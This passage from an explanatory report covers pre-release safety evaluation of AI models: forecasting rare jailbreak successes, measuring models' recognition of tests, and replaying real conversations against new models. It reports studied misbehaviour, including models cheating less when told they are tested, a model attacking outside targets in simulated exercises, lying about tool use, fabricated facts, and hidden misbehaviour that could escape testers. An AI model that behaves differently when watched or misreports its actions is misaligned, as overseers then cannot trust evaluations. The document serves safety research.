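$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

when $n$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test, then use the formula for a much larger $n$. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then $-\ln Q(n)$ falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in $n$:

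| One query in | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The team can also use the forecast probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one harmful reply across all queries. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 20,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is more than 99%.

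Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the extreme ones, was too low in 72% of cases. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

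A team can use a forecast that may be off by a factor of ten to judge whether to expect a failure every day or every few years, but not to settle a close release decision. Because the method relies on only ten values, a different set of test queries could give a noticeably different forecast. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but people who want harmful output change their approach when one fails. The judge's errors would be another problem for the retailer. If the judge wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, harmless queries will appear to have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, which could hide the real differences between them.

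More recently, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, proposed oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the excess. For example, if 1% of the retailer's customers mention heat or smoke, the team could test 1,000 of those conversations. Five failures would mean a rate of 0.5% in that group, which would add 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The other 99% of conversations need a separate test. If 1,000 of them produced no failures, the usual upper bound on their failure rate would be 0.3%.

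### How researchers measure recognition

Every calculation so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does with real users. That assumption is less certain if the model can distinguish a test from real use. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it thought they were testing it.

Researchers can measure recognition by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. They can also search the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, either for statements that it is in a test or for any thoughts about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI calls the latter metagaming. Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2:

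| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column measures an ability, and the other two measure what the model does without prompting. The model could identify every SWE-bench transcript when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as the task format. The model never mentioned an alignment test in its SWE-bench reasoning, which is unsurprising because SWE-bench tests coding skill.

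Models appear to be recognising tests more often. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI then reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognition than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that future versions will always know when they are in a test unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, but a team would be unwise to assume that a new model can't recognise when it is being tested.

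A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic examines its models' internal activity as well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such recognition in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36% for three earlier models. This figure isn't comparable with Apollo's, because Anthropic counts a transcript only if a judge connects the model's recognition to something the model did.

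### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 suggests that recognising the test influenced behaviour, but cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how large the influence was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

An experiment can measure the effect by changing only whether the model believes it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. One version of the prompt opened with the statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. This cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is direct evidence that belief in a test can make a model behave better, but it comes from a single task,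 and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling a model about a test may also have a different effect from letting it work this out.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated security exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute could not yet tell how far this belief influenced the attacks, and other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking similar actions.

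OpenAI made a partial check by comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations. When OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. Test recognition that appeared in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though recognition they didn't mention still could.

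A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. A pass is about ten times as likely from the safe model. If the unsafe model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass is only 1.1 times as likely from the safe one, so it is almost no evidence of safety. Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra substantial evidence either way, because the model recognised tests so often and the testing period was short.

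After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible problems. A model that hides its misbehaviour could have a cleaner record than an honest model that makes visible mistakes. METR argues that outside testers can't rule out hidden misbehaviour before a release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Most of the retailer's problems depend less on whether the model recognises a test. An assistant that retrieves last year's refund page, for example, will probably give the wrong refund period either way. Recognition matters more for failures that the model could avoid if it detected a test, such as reporting a refund that it never made.

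### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Building a test from real use makes it harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data to improve models, and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. They used a language-model judge to measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred in these replies, and took that rate as the forecast for real use. After the model's release, they used the same judge to measure the actual rate.

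For GPT-5.4, the researchers settled the forecasts after its release but before they looked at the results. Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

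The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, but the forecast for the browser trick was too low by a factor of 21. Across three releases, forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to achieve because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the published rates, and reusing the previous model's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The forecasts were closer to the actual rates than the previous model's rates were for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and no closer on average.

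Replay was more useful for behaviours that changed a lot. Where the rate of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts, predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13. A developer can therefore use replay to warn of large changes, but shouldn't trust the exact rates.

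Replay also largely solved the recognition problem for GPT-5.2. When asked, the model classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Replay worked less well for GPT-6 Astra on the staff coding tasks, where the model's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work by a mixture of models. These tasks are harder to replay because the model uses tools. Letting an unreleased model use the live tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so another language model has to invent many of the tools' responses.

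The main weakness of the method is that the old model wrote the earlier part of each conversation. Suppose the retailer's old assistant always asks for an order number first, while the new one would ask for a photo of the damage. Replaying the third message then tests the new assistant in a conversation it would never have had. The replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show whether the customer would have become confused or a small error would have grown over the next ten messages.

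This gap mattered less than expected in OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations begun by GPT-5.2 and others it had begun itself, and no behaviour's rate differed between the two sets by more than a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest forecast errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. In preliminary trials, simulating several more messages did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the two models are closely related and have similar uses. If the retailer's new assistant could cancel orders and the old one could not, customers would start asking it to, and no old conversation would include its replies to those requests.

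Replay is also likely to miss the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. The retailer could replay a month of its own traces, about 30,000 conversations, against a copy of its order system. Even if every reply in the replay were safe, the assistant might still give a harmful reply about once every ten days. If the harm is an oversized refund, the engineer can prevent it more reliably by having the payment software reject any refund larger than the order's price, whatever the assistant writes.
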